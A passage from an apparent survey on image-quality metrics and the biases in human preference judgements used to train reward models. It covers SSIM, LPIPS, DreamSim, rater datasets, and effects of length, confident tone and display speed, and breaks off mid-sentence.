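for distances P up to P*. Here D* is the minimum squared error and P* is the distance of the conditional mean from natural images. Because of the square, closing half of this distance costs only a quarter of the extra error. The second row of the table is such a halfway point: its MSE has risen by 0.031 out of a possible 0.125. Yet by total variation it is no better than the full blur, because a judge can spot either one every time. Blau and Michaeli say that it is still an open question which distance best matches human perception.

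They also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs by a factor of four. Under each of the six distortion formulas they used, no program combined very low distortion with very high perceptual quality. The best-looking programs had nearly √2 times the lowest root-mean-square error, or about twice the lowest MSE, as the theory would suggest.

A poor program can improve in both accuracy and appearance until it gets close to the limit set by the theorem. The theorem does not apply if the damaged copy completely determines the original. It therefore does not explain the retinal encoder's errors, because the encoder received the exact target digit and its errors came from the implant and from wrong user parameters.

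"Perceptual quality" in this sense also differs from what a rater judges when comparing two images with an original. A program that ignored its input and produced random photographs would score perfectly, and one that fills in invented detail can too. Conversely, every output in the table's third row is a flawless line, and a judge can detect the program only because its lines are always in the same place. The theorem explains why low-error restorations tend to look unnatural, but it does not predict which of two imperfect copies people will consider closer to the original.

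### Structural similarity

The best-known attempt to predict that judgement is structural similarity, or SSIM. Instead of comparing single pixels, it compares small patches in three respects:

luminance = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

structure = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its pixels, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C prevent division by zero. SSIM is the product of the three terms, averaged over the image. Identical images score 1. A multiscale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image.

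SSIM takes better account of texture than MSE does. If a reconstruction halves the contrast of a texture, SSIM's contrast term drops to about 0.8 whether the texture's original standard deviation was 0.3 or 0.1. The MSE is nine times larger at 0.3 than at 0.1, so a network trained on MSE reduces its loss only slightly by preserving faint detail.

But SSIM does not solve the problem of the moved line. If the row of four pixels counts as one patch, flat grey still scores higher (about 0) than the line moved by one pixel (−0.33). For the ambiguous line, the smear scores 0.5 and a sharp guess averages 0.33. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that the designers of SSIM did not intend it for images in which things have moved.

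### An early test with raters

Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether people prefer images from a network trained to maximise SSIM over images from one trained to minimise MSE. Both networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. They had the same design and compressed greyscale photographs of 32 × 32 pixels into 256 binary values. Online raters saw the original between the two reconstructions and picked the reconstruction they preferred.

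In the first study, 20 people judged the same 100 images, and a majority preferred the MSE reconstruction for only one of them. In the second, 20 new participants each judged a different set of 100 images. They chose the SSIM reconstruction for 86.25% of the images, with individual rates ranging from 63% to 99%.

Not all of these choices went against pixel error, because the network trained on MSE had the lower MSE on only 69.71% of held-out images. If the raters' images were typical, someone choosing by MSE would have picked the SSIM reconstruction for about 30% of them. The raters picked it for 86%, so they must have gone against MSE on at least 56%. Random choices would have split the images evenly, so this divergence is systematic. The size of the preference is less certain, because the network trained on MSE may have been a weak baseline. One would expect it to have the lower MSE on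 more than 70% of images.

Snell and colleagues then trained larger networks on 96 × 96-pixel photographs and added a third loss, the mean absolute error, because squaring gives large errors so much weight. Raters ranked the MS-SSIM reconstruction best in 709 of 1,000 cases, against 333 expected by chance. The figure was 992 with a probabilistic type of autoencoder. MS-SSIM also beat the mean absolute error, so the preference was not just a reaction to squaring the errors. Its advantage seemed to come from fine detail, such as the faces of monkeys and cats, and was smaller for images with little texture. However, Snell and colleagues asked which reconstruction people preferred, which is slightly different from asking which is closer to the original.

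### Metrics built from neural networks

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer of such a network contains many channels, which respond to different features, from edges and colours in the early layers to parts of objects in the later ones. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

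1. The network processes both images, and the program records the responses of several layers at every position.
2. The program rescales the responses at each position to a common length.
3. It subtracts one image's responses from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight and squares the result.
4. It averages over positions and adds up the layers.

In the simplest version, human choices determine only the channel weights. Even with equal channel weights, three recognition networks agreed with raters 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for both squared error and SSIM. A network with random weights agreed with them 64% of the time, so most of the advantage comes from what the networks have learned rather than their design.

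Zhang and colleagues also used the human choices to adjust the whole network. Compared with adjusting the channel weights alone, this improved predictions for the kinds of distortion used in training but made them slightly worse for the outputs of real image-processing programs. A metric fitted closely to people's choices can therefore learn the peculiarities of one set of comparisons.

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric for larger differences between images, such as changes in pose, perspective or the number of objects. It combines three large pretrained vision networks, with small adjustments learned from human choices, and compares whole images instead of patches.

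### Three collections of comparisons

Most of the evidence on how well these metrics match human judgments comes from three public collections. Each item in these collections is a triplet of a reference image and two alternatives, and raters pick the alternative closer to the reference.

Zhang and colleagues built BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, from 64 × 64 pixel patches. They chose small patches partly so that the meaning of the picture would influence raters less. Some patches have traditional distortions such as noise, blur, compression, shifts and changes of colour. Others come from 96 networks that the researchers trained briefly to produce typical artefacts. A third group comes from real programs that enlarge photographs, sharpen video, colour black-and-white pictures or generate frames between existing ones. Raters made 484,000 judgements, two for each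 training triplet and five for each test triplet, and took about three seconds per judgement.

For *PieAPP*, Prashnani, Cai and colleagues (2018) built a dataset with fewer images but many more judgements of each pair. They took 200 reference images of 256 × 256 pixels and applied 75 distortions, 31 of which they reserved for testing. About 40 people judged each pair shown. To save money, the researchers collected answers for only some of the training pairs and used a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers to estimate the rest. They first checked the model on 630 pairs with 100 answers each, and its predicted shares were close to the observed ones. In one of their examples, 88% of people chose the image with almost twice the root-mean-square error, while thirteen existing metrics, including SSIM, gave the other image a better score.

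NIGHTS is the collection of image triplets used in *DreamSim*. Fu and colleagues produced the images with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. All three images in a triplet come from the same short prompt, such as "an image of a" followed by a category, but from different random starting points, so none is a damaged copy of another. The researchers wanted judgements that are nearly automatic and shared by all observers, according to the paper's abstract. Up to ten people judged each of the roughly 20,000 triplets, and the published label records only which image the majority chose.

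### How often the metrics agree with people

Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) made the most recent comparison on all three collections, in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*. They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied Chinese paintings. For BAPPS and PieAPP, a metric's score is the probability that it makes the same choice as a random rater. For NIGHTS, it is the share of triplets on which the metric matches the majority. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

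| | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Two people | 73.1% | 68.7% | – |
| Theoretical ceiling | 79.7% | 76.6% | 100% |

The ceiling is the score of a metric that always picks the majority's choice. If four out of five raters pick A, that metric agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. Two random raters agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a metric can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

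The BAPPS figure for agreement between two people is too high because the formula sometimes pairs a rater with themselves, which always counts as agreement. The effect is large with only five raters per triplet. Five people tossing coins would appear to agree 60% of the time. Leaving out these self-pairs lowers the BAPPS figure from 73.1% to 66.4%, but lowers the PieAPP figure, which is based on about 40 raters per pair, only to 67.9%. The BAPPS ceiling is also too high. Five coin-tossers always produce a majority, and a metric that always matched it would score 69%.

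PSNR trails a second person by only about three points on BAPPS, but by more than nine on PieAPP. The BAPPS average also hides large differences between distortions. The first column of figures in the table below comes from the values Zhang and colleagues published for each group, again without self-pairs, and the others come from Zhao, Lin and Zhu.

| Source of the distortion in BAPPS | Two different people | PSNR | DreamSim |
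|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional distortions | 76.0% | 57.3% | 77.1% |
| Briefly trained networks | 80.5% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Enlarging photographs | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.5% |
| Colouring photographs | 61.0% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| Sharpening video | 58.9% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Generating video frames | 60.8% | 54.3% | 63.2% |

PSNR matches a rater about as often as another rater does on the artefacts of briefly trained networks, probably because one of the two patches is much worse by any standard. PSNR also does as well as a second rater on coloured photographs and sharpened video, but raters were close to evenly split on those. They may have found the options equally good or wanted different things, so this result is not evidence that they were choosing by pixel error.

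PSNR does far worse on traditional distortions, where people agree with each other about three quarters of the time. This group mixes shifts and warps with blur, noise and changes of brightness. A slight shift of a textured patch changes nearly every pixel, but people barely notice it. They notice blurring more, even though it changes the pixel values less. PSNR does better on LIVE, the older collection of rated images, which has more conventional distortions such as compression, noise, blur and transmission errors. Its ranking there has a correlation of 0.925 with the human ratings, compared with 0.955 for the best metric tested.

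On NIGHTS, PSNR is barely better than guessing. Two generated pictures of a dog differ at almost every pixel, and the size of the difference depends mostly on where the dog stands and how bright the background is. LPIPS is right about three quarters of the time and DreamSim almost always. DreamSim has an advantage because it was trained on the training part of the same collection. But DISTS, another network-based metric, reached 86%, and CLIP, a general network for matching images with text, reached 84%. NIGHTS is also easier than the other collections in one respect, because Fu and colleagues aimed for triplets on which people agree. An individual rater would not always match the majority, so the 100% ceiling overstates how consistent people are.

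The metrics that beat PSNR still differ in which kinds of images they work well on and which faults they penalise more. In *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) derived a metric from the errors that a noise-removing network makes around each image, without using human judgements. On three standard collections of rated images, its rankings matched people's about as well as those of metrics trained on human choices. It did poorly on a collection of textures, where people are expected to judge two views of the same brick wall more alike than a clean view and a blurred copy of it. A variant did well on textures but poorly on the standard collections. DISTS tends to rank noisy images above blurred ones, while the metric from Ohayon and colleagues does the reverse.

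### A model of the observer

It is hard to tell from a score of 70% what people are comparing, so Zhao, Lin and Zhu fitted a model of how a rater might reach a decision. It extends Thurstone's model, in which each look at an option gives the rater a noisy impression of its quality. In the extended model, the impression is a point in N-dimensional space, and quality is the distance from the reference.

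Each image x has a bell-shaped cloud of possible impressions, with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x), which describes the cloud's size and shape. To predict a choice, the model draws one impression of the reference, r, and one of each alternative, a and b. It then computes the distance of each alternative from the reference, here for a:

distance = (Σₘ αₘ · |aₘ − rₘ|^p)^(1/p)

The sum runs over the dimensions m. The weights α determine how much each dimension counts, and p determines how the differences combine. The model picks the closer alternative. Repeating the draw 64 times gives an estimate of the probability of each choice.

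Suppose images differ in two dimensions, texture and colour, with equal weights of 1 and p = 2. Alternative A differs from the reference by 1 in texture only, and B by 1.2 in colour only. A is closer on average, but because the impressions are noisy, the model sometimes picks B. If the weight of colour falls to 0.5 and the images stay the same, B's distance drops to 0.85 and the model usually picks B.

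The positions μ(x) are weighted sums of features from CORnet-S, a recognition network whose four blocks correspond to successive areas of the primate visual system. These run from V1, which responds to simple local patterns, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to whole objects. Zhao, Lin and Zhu left this network unchanged and fitted the rest of the model to the human choices. The fitted model matched 68.8% of raters' choices in BAPPS, 71.0% in PieAPP, and 85.9% of the majority choices in NIGHTS. That is about as good as the best existing metrics, except for DreamSim on NIGHTS.

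They then varied N to find the smallest number of dimensions that gave 95% of the model's best improvement over guessing. With features from all four areas, this number was 3 for BAPPS, 9 for PieAPP and 96 for NIGHTS. About ten dimensions are enough for judgements of low-level distortion, while judgements of content need roughly ten times as many. A second set of content judgements, taken from web image search, also needed 96.

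Photographs are easy to compress, but that alone does not explain the small numbers of dimensions. The researchers compressed each picture by keeping only its strongest frequency components, much as the JPEG format does. With two components in each of three colour channels, or six numbers in all, agreement on BAPPS was 56.6%. The model with six dimensions reached 68.6%, and the compressed pictures needed about 200 components per channel to match it.

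The exact dimension counts are much less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of task. For NIGHTS, features from a different recognition network gave almost the same accuracy, 84.8%, with only 24 dimensions. Replacing the noisy impressions with a Bradley–Terry model left accuracy at 85.9% but raised the count from 96 to 256. The 95% criterion is also relative to the model's own best score, so the three dimensions for BAPPS account for most of what this model can predict. Weaker influences may also affect people's judgements, but the model could miss them or they could be lost in the noise of a few judgements per triplet.

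### What the dimensions reveal about raters

With only two dimensions, the researchers could lay out images by their positions and see what each dimension represented. For BAPPS, one dimension ran from coarse to fine texture and the other followed colour. The layout for PieAPP was similar. For NIGHTS, one dimension separated pictures of a single subject from pictures with many repeated elements, and the other again followed colour. In larger models, the dimensions for NIGHTS drew more on features of objects and their parts, while those for BAPPS and PieAPP drew mostly on colour and texture.

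A model fitted to BAPPS predicted PieAPP almost as well as one fitted to PieAPP itself, 70.7% against 71.0%. The gap was larger on NIGHTS, where it reached 82.5%, against 85.9% for a model fitted to NIGHTS. This supports the view that people's criteria change with the task. A loss that is built from human choices and suits compression artefacts may therefore be the wrong one for judging whether a picture shows the right thing.

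The dimensions do not show why a rater chose an image. A texture dimension could predict someone's choices because that person dislikes noise, because fine detail makes the object recognisable, or because sharp images look more expensive. The labels "texture" and "colour" are the researchers' descriptions of the layouts, and no rater gave reasons. The model can find only dimensions that its recognition network already represents. Because the Bradley–Terry version predicts choices about equally well, the data do not confirm that people compare noisy impressions as the model assumes.

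The model also treats all raters as one observer, so it would probably represent disagreement between people with opposite tastes as one person's hesitation. Zhao, Lin and Zhu warn against reading the fitted noise as a direct measure of human uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues worried that raters can decide for themselves what counts as similar, such as whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. To check whether the BAPPS choices reflected more than such decisions, they ran a second test that had correct answers. People saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same or different. The metrics that best predicted the choices between distorted patches were mostly also the best predictors of which patches people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.928. This suggests that choices about low-level distortions depend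 largely on what people can see.

There is no general check for whether two pictures of dogs are alike, because the answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore has raters compare images on a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. The resulting metric takes the name of the aspect as an input along with the images.

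## Attention, context and unstated criteria in human choices

Asking raters to judge a specific aspect, such as lighting or pose, narrows what they compare, but many annotation tasks do not specify a criterion. The recorded choice then shows which option the rater picked, but not whether they weighed the options or guessed, or whether they would have chosen differently if asked differently.

### Eye movements before a choice

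In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while they chose between two AI-generated images. Thirty participants each judged 60 pairs, for a total of 1,800 trials. The screen showed a text prompt and two images made from it. Participants had no time limit and no stated criteria. They picked an image with an arrow key, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had excluded images with severe faults, so the choices mostly depended on subtle differences.

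Participants took 11 seconds on average to choose. They looked at the two images about equally until about one second before the key press. Their gaze then shifted towards the image they were about to pick, reaching about 80% at the moment of decision. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

The last place a participant looked predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, which is unsurprising if people look at what they are about to select. The first place they looked did not predict the choice. A statistical model that left out the last look still reached 68% accuracy, using measures such as total looking time and the number of returns to each image. The differences between chosen and unchosen images were small but consistent, with participants spending 2.30 seconds on the chosen image and 2.13 on the other.

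Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded gaze but did not steer it, so their study does not show that looking at an image makes people prefer it. They do cite earlier evidence that gaze can influence a preference as well as follow it. A participant may look longer at an image because they already like it or because it has more to check. The analysis also treats each image as a whole, so a long look at a hand could mean that the participant admired it or was checking for a sixth finger.

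Participants switched between the images more often when they were less confident, at 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Eye-tracking might therefore help designers find hesitant choices in a dataset. It is less clear whether those choices are worse training data, because no participant judged the same pair twice, so the study cannot show who would have changed their mind.

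### Preferences that depend on the question

A reward model assumes that raters have scores in their heads before anyone asks. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while they answer. Some of it comes from experiments on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

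- Bet A: a 97% chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1
- Bet B: a 31% chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.85 and $3.93. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safer of two bets three times out of three, but bid more for the riskier one each time. He bid 400 points for the safer bet every time, which was the most it could pay, and 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier one. Either bet would have earned him about 385 points on average.

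Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize dominates prices but not choices. They later reproduced the effect in a Las Vegas casino, with experienced gamblers playing for real money.

The student ranked the bets differently when he priced them than when he chose between them, but each method gave the same order every time, so he was not answering at random. A learner fitted to his prices would rank the riskier bet first, while one fitted to his choices would rank it second, and more data would reduce the uncertainty in both rankings. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different orders. Pairwise comparisons have practical advantages over ratings, but these reversals mean that the comparisons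 may also measure something slightly different.

Wording and order can have similar effects. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", and that the order of options can influence their choices. But order does not always matter. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the answer in the first position won 49.9% of about 137,000 votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

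### Annotations without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some annotations record no preference at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier.

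Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in AI training data by searching PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, for people who had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

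In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Some of the drift in these ratings may come from how people use a scale, which a direct comparison would avoid. The 44 cases are also a selection of the worst. Among all near-identical pairs in PRISM, about 80% had scores within 15 points of each other. The label "non-attitude" depends on the researchers' view that a greeting gives nobody a reason for a preference, but someone tired of canned greetings might have one.

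The direction of the inconsistent raters' judgments matters more for safety. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the effect of this filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

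One reply to this argument is that picking A over B in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference for A, which a learner can use. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it often does, but they object that the same 75% can also come from someone with no preference, or from a feature of the task that a model should not learn.

Suppose a rater repeatedly compares a short answer, A, with a long one, B. The rater picks A in three sessions out of four, when in a hurry, and B in the fourth. A second rater always picks the answer on the left, where A appears 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model scores A 1.10 higher than B in both cases. Showing A on each side equally often would remove A's lead for the second rater but not for the first. The first rater's choices are usable, though they would mislead a designer whose users are rarely in a hurry. Choices that vary are therefore useful when they depend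 on something the designer also cares about, and when raters encounter it about as often as users will.

### Confident wording

For text, which has no equivalent of pixel error, the stated objective is usually an instruction, such as to pick the more helpful answer, or a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of how closely overall judgements follow such criteria. One group of crowdworkers marked answers for ten types of error, and a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

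The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answer was assertive. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors when an answer was paired with the wrong question, although the mismatch did not make any fact wrong. A rater's general impression of an answer can therefore influence their judgement of a specific criterion, which limits how much a rubric can help.

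In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of tone with 800 participants. Each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario. In some explanations, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound explanations.

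Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error under neutral wording, about 38% would report it under confident wording. But the confident tone barely changed how far participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect. Because the 39% estimate pools flawed and sound explanations, the tone may have made people more reluctant to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

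*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that speakers of every language tested relied too heavily on answers that expressed strong certainty. GPT-4o expressed such certainty more often in some languages than in others. In Japanese, 59% of its confidence markers were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty.

Hedges on an AI partner's contributions help only if they appear on the incorrect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first tested hedges on all of the incorrect contributions and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the incorrect contributions fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When hedges were instead placed using the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions hedged by mistake dropped from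 87% to 49%.

### Length and formatting

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to write documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality for 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the documents, either by comparing pairs or by applying an expert rubric. In comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

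But picking the longer document would have been right in 99.3% of the comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers therefore judged 300 of their pairs again, after the researchers had replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

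after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is everything else. The two results give L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. This share is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers. It also does not measure bias, since a longer document may contain more useful analysis. In the original comparisons, the lawyers' success rate barely rose with the difference in length, from 64% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences to 66% for the quarter with the largest.

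The preference for longer answers is weaker in other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest in a dataset where most pairs differed little in length, whereas half of the pairs in the legal study differed by about 600 words or more. A modest average preference can still matter where mistakes are serious. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers in pairwise comparisons of clinical responses tended to be longer, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores were negatively associated with safety-critical rubric items.

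Long answers also tend to contain more bold text, headings and lists, which makes it hard to credit any one feature. In their study of compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the features together by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ · Δf)

Here β is the strength of the language model that wrote the answer, Δf is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and γ is that feature's association with votes. The last column of the table gives the result as the expected share of votes when the answers are otherwise evenly matched.

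| Feature | Change in odds per standard deviation | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7%, not significant | 50.4% |

On its own, bold text went with 27% higher odds, so more than half of its apparent effect is due to accompanying features. The rest may still reflect quality, since a capable model may also organise its answers better. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Its correlation with one broad index of capability fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Only an experiment that changes the formatting and keeps the content constant could separate the effect of formatting from that of quality.

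### One text, two ways of displaying it

The same website has also run an accidental experiment on display speed. From March 2026, when a visitor's first question was one that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing the stored answer at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 26 percentage points. In their data, 265 texts were shown both ways with identical wording. These texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

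The site's designers had expected that any effect of speed would favour faster answers. Visitors may have thought less work went into an instant answer, or found gradual text easier to follow. The votes are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Visitors did not simply favour slower answers, because those that took longer than usual to appear in full gained no detectable advantage.

Visitors could also give reasons for their votes. They described the instantly displayed texts as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. A designer reading these comments would conclude that the content needed work. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore an unreliable way to find out what their choices depend on.

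### How much of a preference fits into written criteria

Display speed is easy to describe once someone thinks to look for it, but other influences may be hard to put into words at all. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, with 317 million judgements. They used decisions that people had already made, such as upvotes, prizes and paper acceptances, instead of asking raters to compare texts.

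For each of 42 prediction tasks, they built three models:

1. The verifiable model uses only what a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.
2. The articulable model also uses criteria in plain words, such as whether every inference has a justification, which a language model scores.
3. The full model also reads the text itself and learns directly from the judgements.

Each model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the articulable model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The full model therefore beat guessing by 0.292, and the written criteria accounted for 0.165 of this, or 57%. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap. The verifiability gap is the corresponding difference between the first two models.

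A gap could simply mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria, then estimated the value of those still missing with capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. The main term of the bound is

missing value ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the estimated chance that the next proposal is new. If a round raised the AUC by 0.004 and μ was one fifth, the missing criteria would add at most 0.001. This assumes that the search finds valuable criteria roughly in order of importance, so the researchers also consider how valuable a rare exception would have to be to close the gap. For the short stories, expanding the list from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

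The opposite risk is that the full model predicts votes from something irrelevant, such as the time of posting. Correcting for up to 70 suspect features lowered its AUC on the stories from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. If the articulable model's score stayed the same, the written criteria would account for a little over 70% of the predictable preference instead of 57%, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

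The articulability gap ranged across tasks from 8% to 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software. It was largest in creative writing and peer review, at 34% to 39%. Humour was easier to explain than the researchers expected, with written criteria covering about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes for jokes. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement. Written criteria covered 64% of the predictable preference for paper prizes, 61% for acceptance decisions and 58% for citations.

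Spangher and colleagues caution that they have not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge, the kind people have but cannot put into words. They have only ruled out some other explanations, including missing criteria, poor wording and weak judges. "Articulable" here also means that a language model can apply the criterion. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, but found it much harder to describe these qualities precisely enough for someone else to score.

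### Which influences a designer would want

To decide whether a model should learn a criterion, a designer can imagine changing only that factor and ask whether the user would be better or worse off. This is a better test than whether the criterion is easy to describe. Nobody would want a chatbot to learn from the effect of display speed, which can be described in one sentence, while a publisher of fiction would want a model to learn originality even though it is hard to define.

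| Influence on choices | Would a designer want it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sound reasoning, legibility | Yes | The user relies on them |
| Originality, a surprising turn | Depends on the task | Welcome in a story, unhelpful in a dosage instruction |
| Position on the screen, instant or gradual display | No | The content is the same |
| Rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged | No | The harm or benefit is the same |
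| Certainty unrelated to accuracy | No | It makes errors harder to notice |
| Hedging | Depends on the answer | Useful on errors, harmful on correct answers |
| Length, formatting, technical vocabulary | Depends on the task and the user | They can add information or get in the way |

In votes on compar:IA, the link between formatting and winning varied by task. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning for programming questions and 6% lower odds for writing tasks. Bold text was associated with 39% higher odds for advice but had no clear effect for translation. These figures are exploratory, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the questions by keyword and did not validate the categories. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the right answer also varies with the user. Experts may want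 precise terminology that would confuse a beginner, and the same person may want a quick reply while browsing and a careful one before an important decision.

Designers can remove some unwanted influences before anyone votes by showing both options in the same way and varying their positions. Influences that depend on the task have to stay, so designers need to record the task and who was asking in the dataset. Neither measure helps when a rater judges by accuracy, as the designer wanted, but prefers a confident false answer because it seems accurate.

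## What a learner recovers when its model of human choice is wrong

Fitting a reward model requires assumptions about which features raters respond to and how their preferences turn into choices. If one of these assumptions is wrong, training still gives every option a score, and with enough data the score is very precise. An invented rater with known feature weights lets us check what such a score means.

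### A rater who also likes sharpness

Suppose a system offers three reconstructions of an image. The rater scores each one as −10 × error + 2 × sharpness and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

| Reconstruction | Error | Sharpness | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |

The rater picks B over A and B over C with probability 0.73 each, and has no preference between A and C. A program that minimises error picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The rater agrees with the program in 27%, 73% and 50% of these comparisons, which averages 50% if all pairs come up equally often. Schoinas and colleagues found about the same rate with their participants, even though this rater cares a good deal about error.

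Now suppose the learner sees only the error of each image and assumes a score of −w × error. Training raises or lowers w until the observed and predicted shares balance, with each pair weighted by its difference in error:

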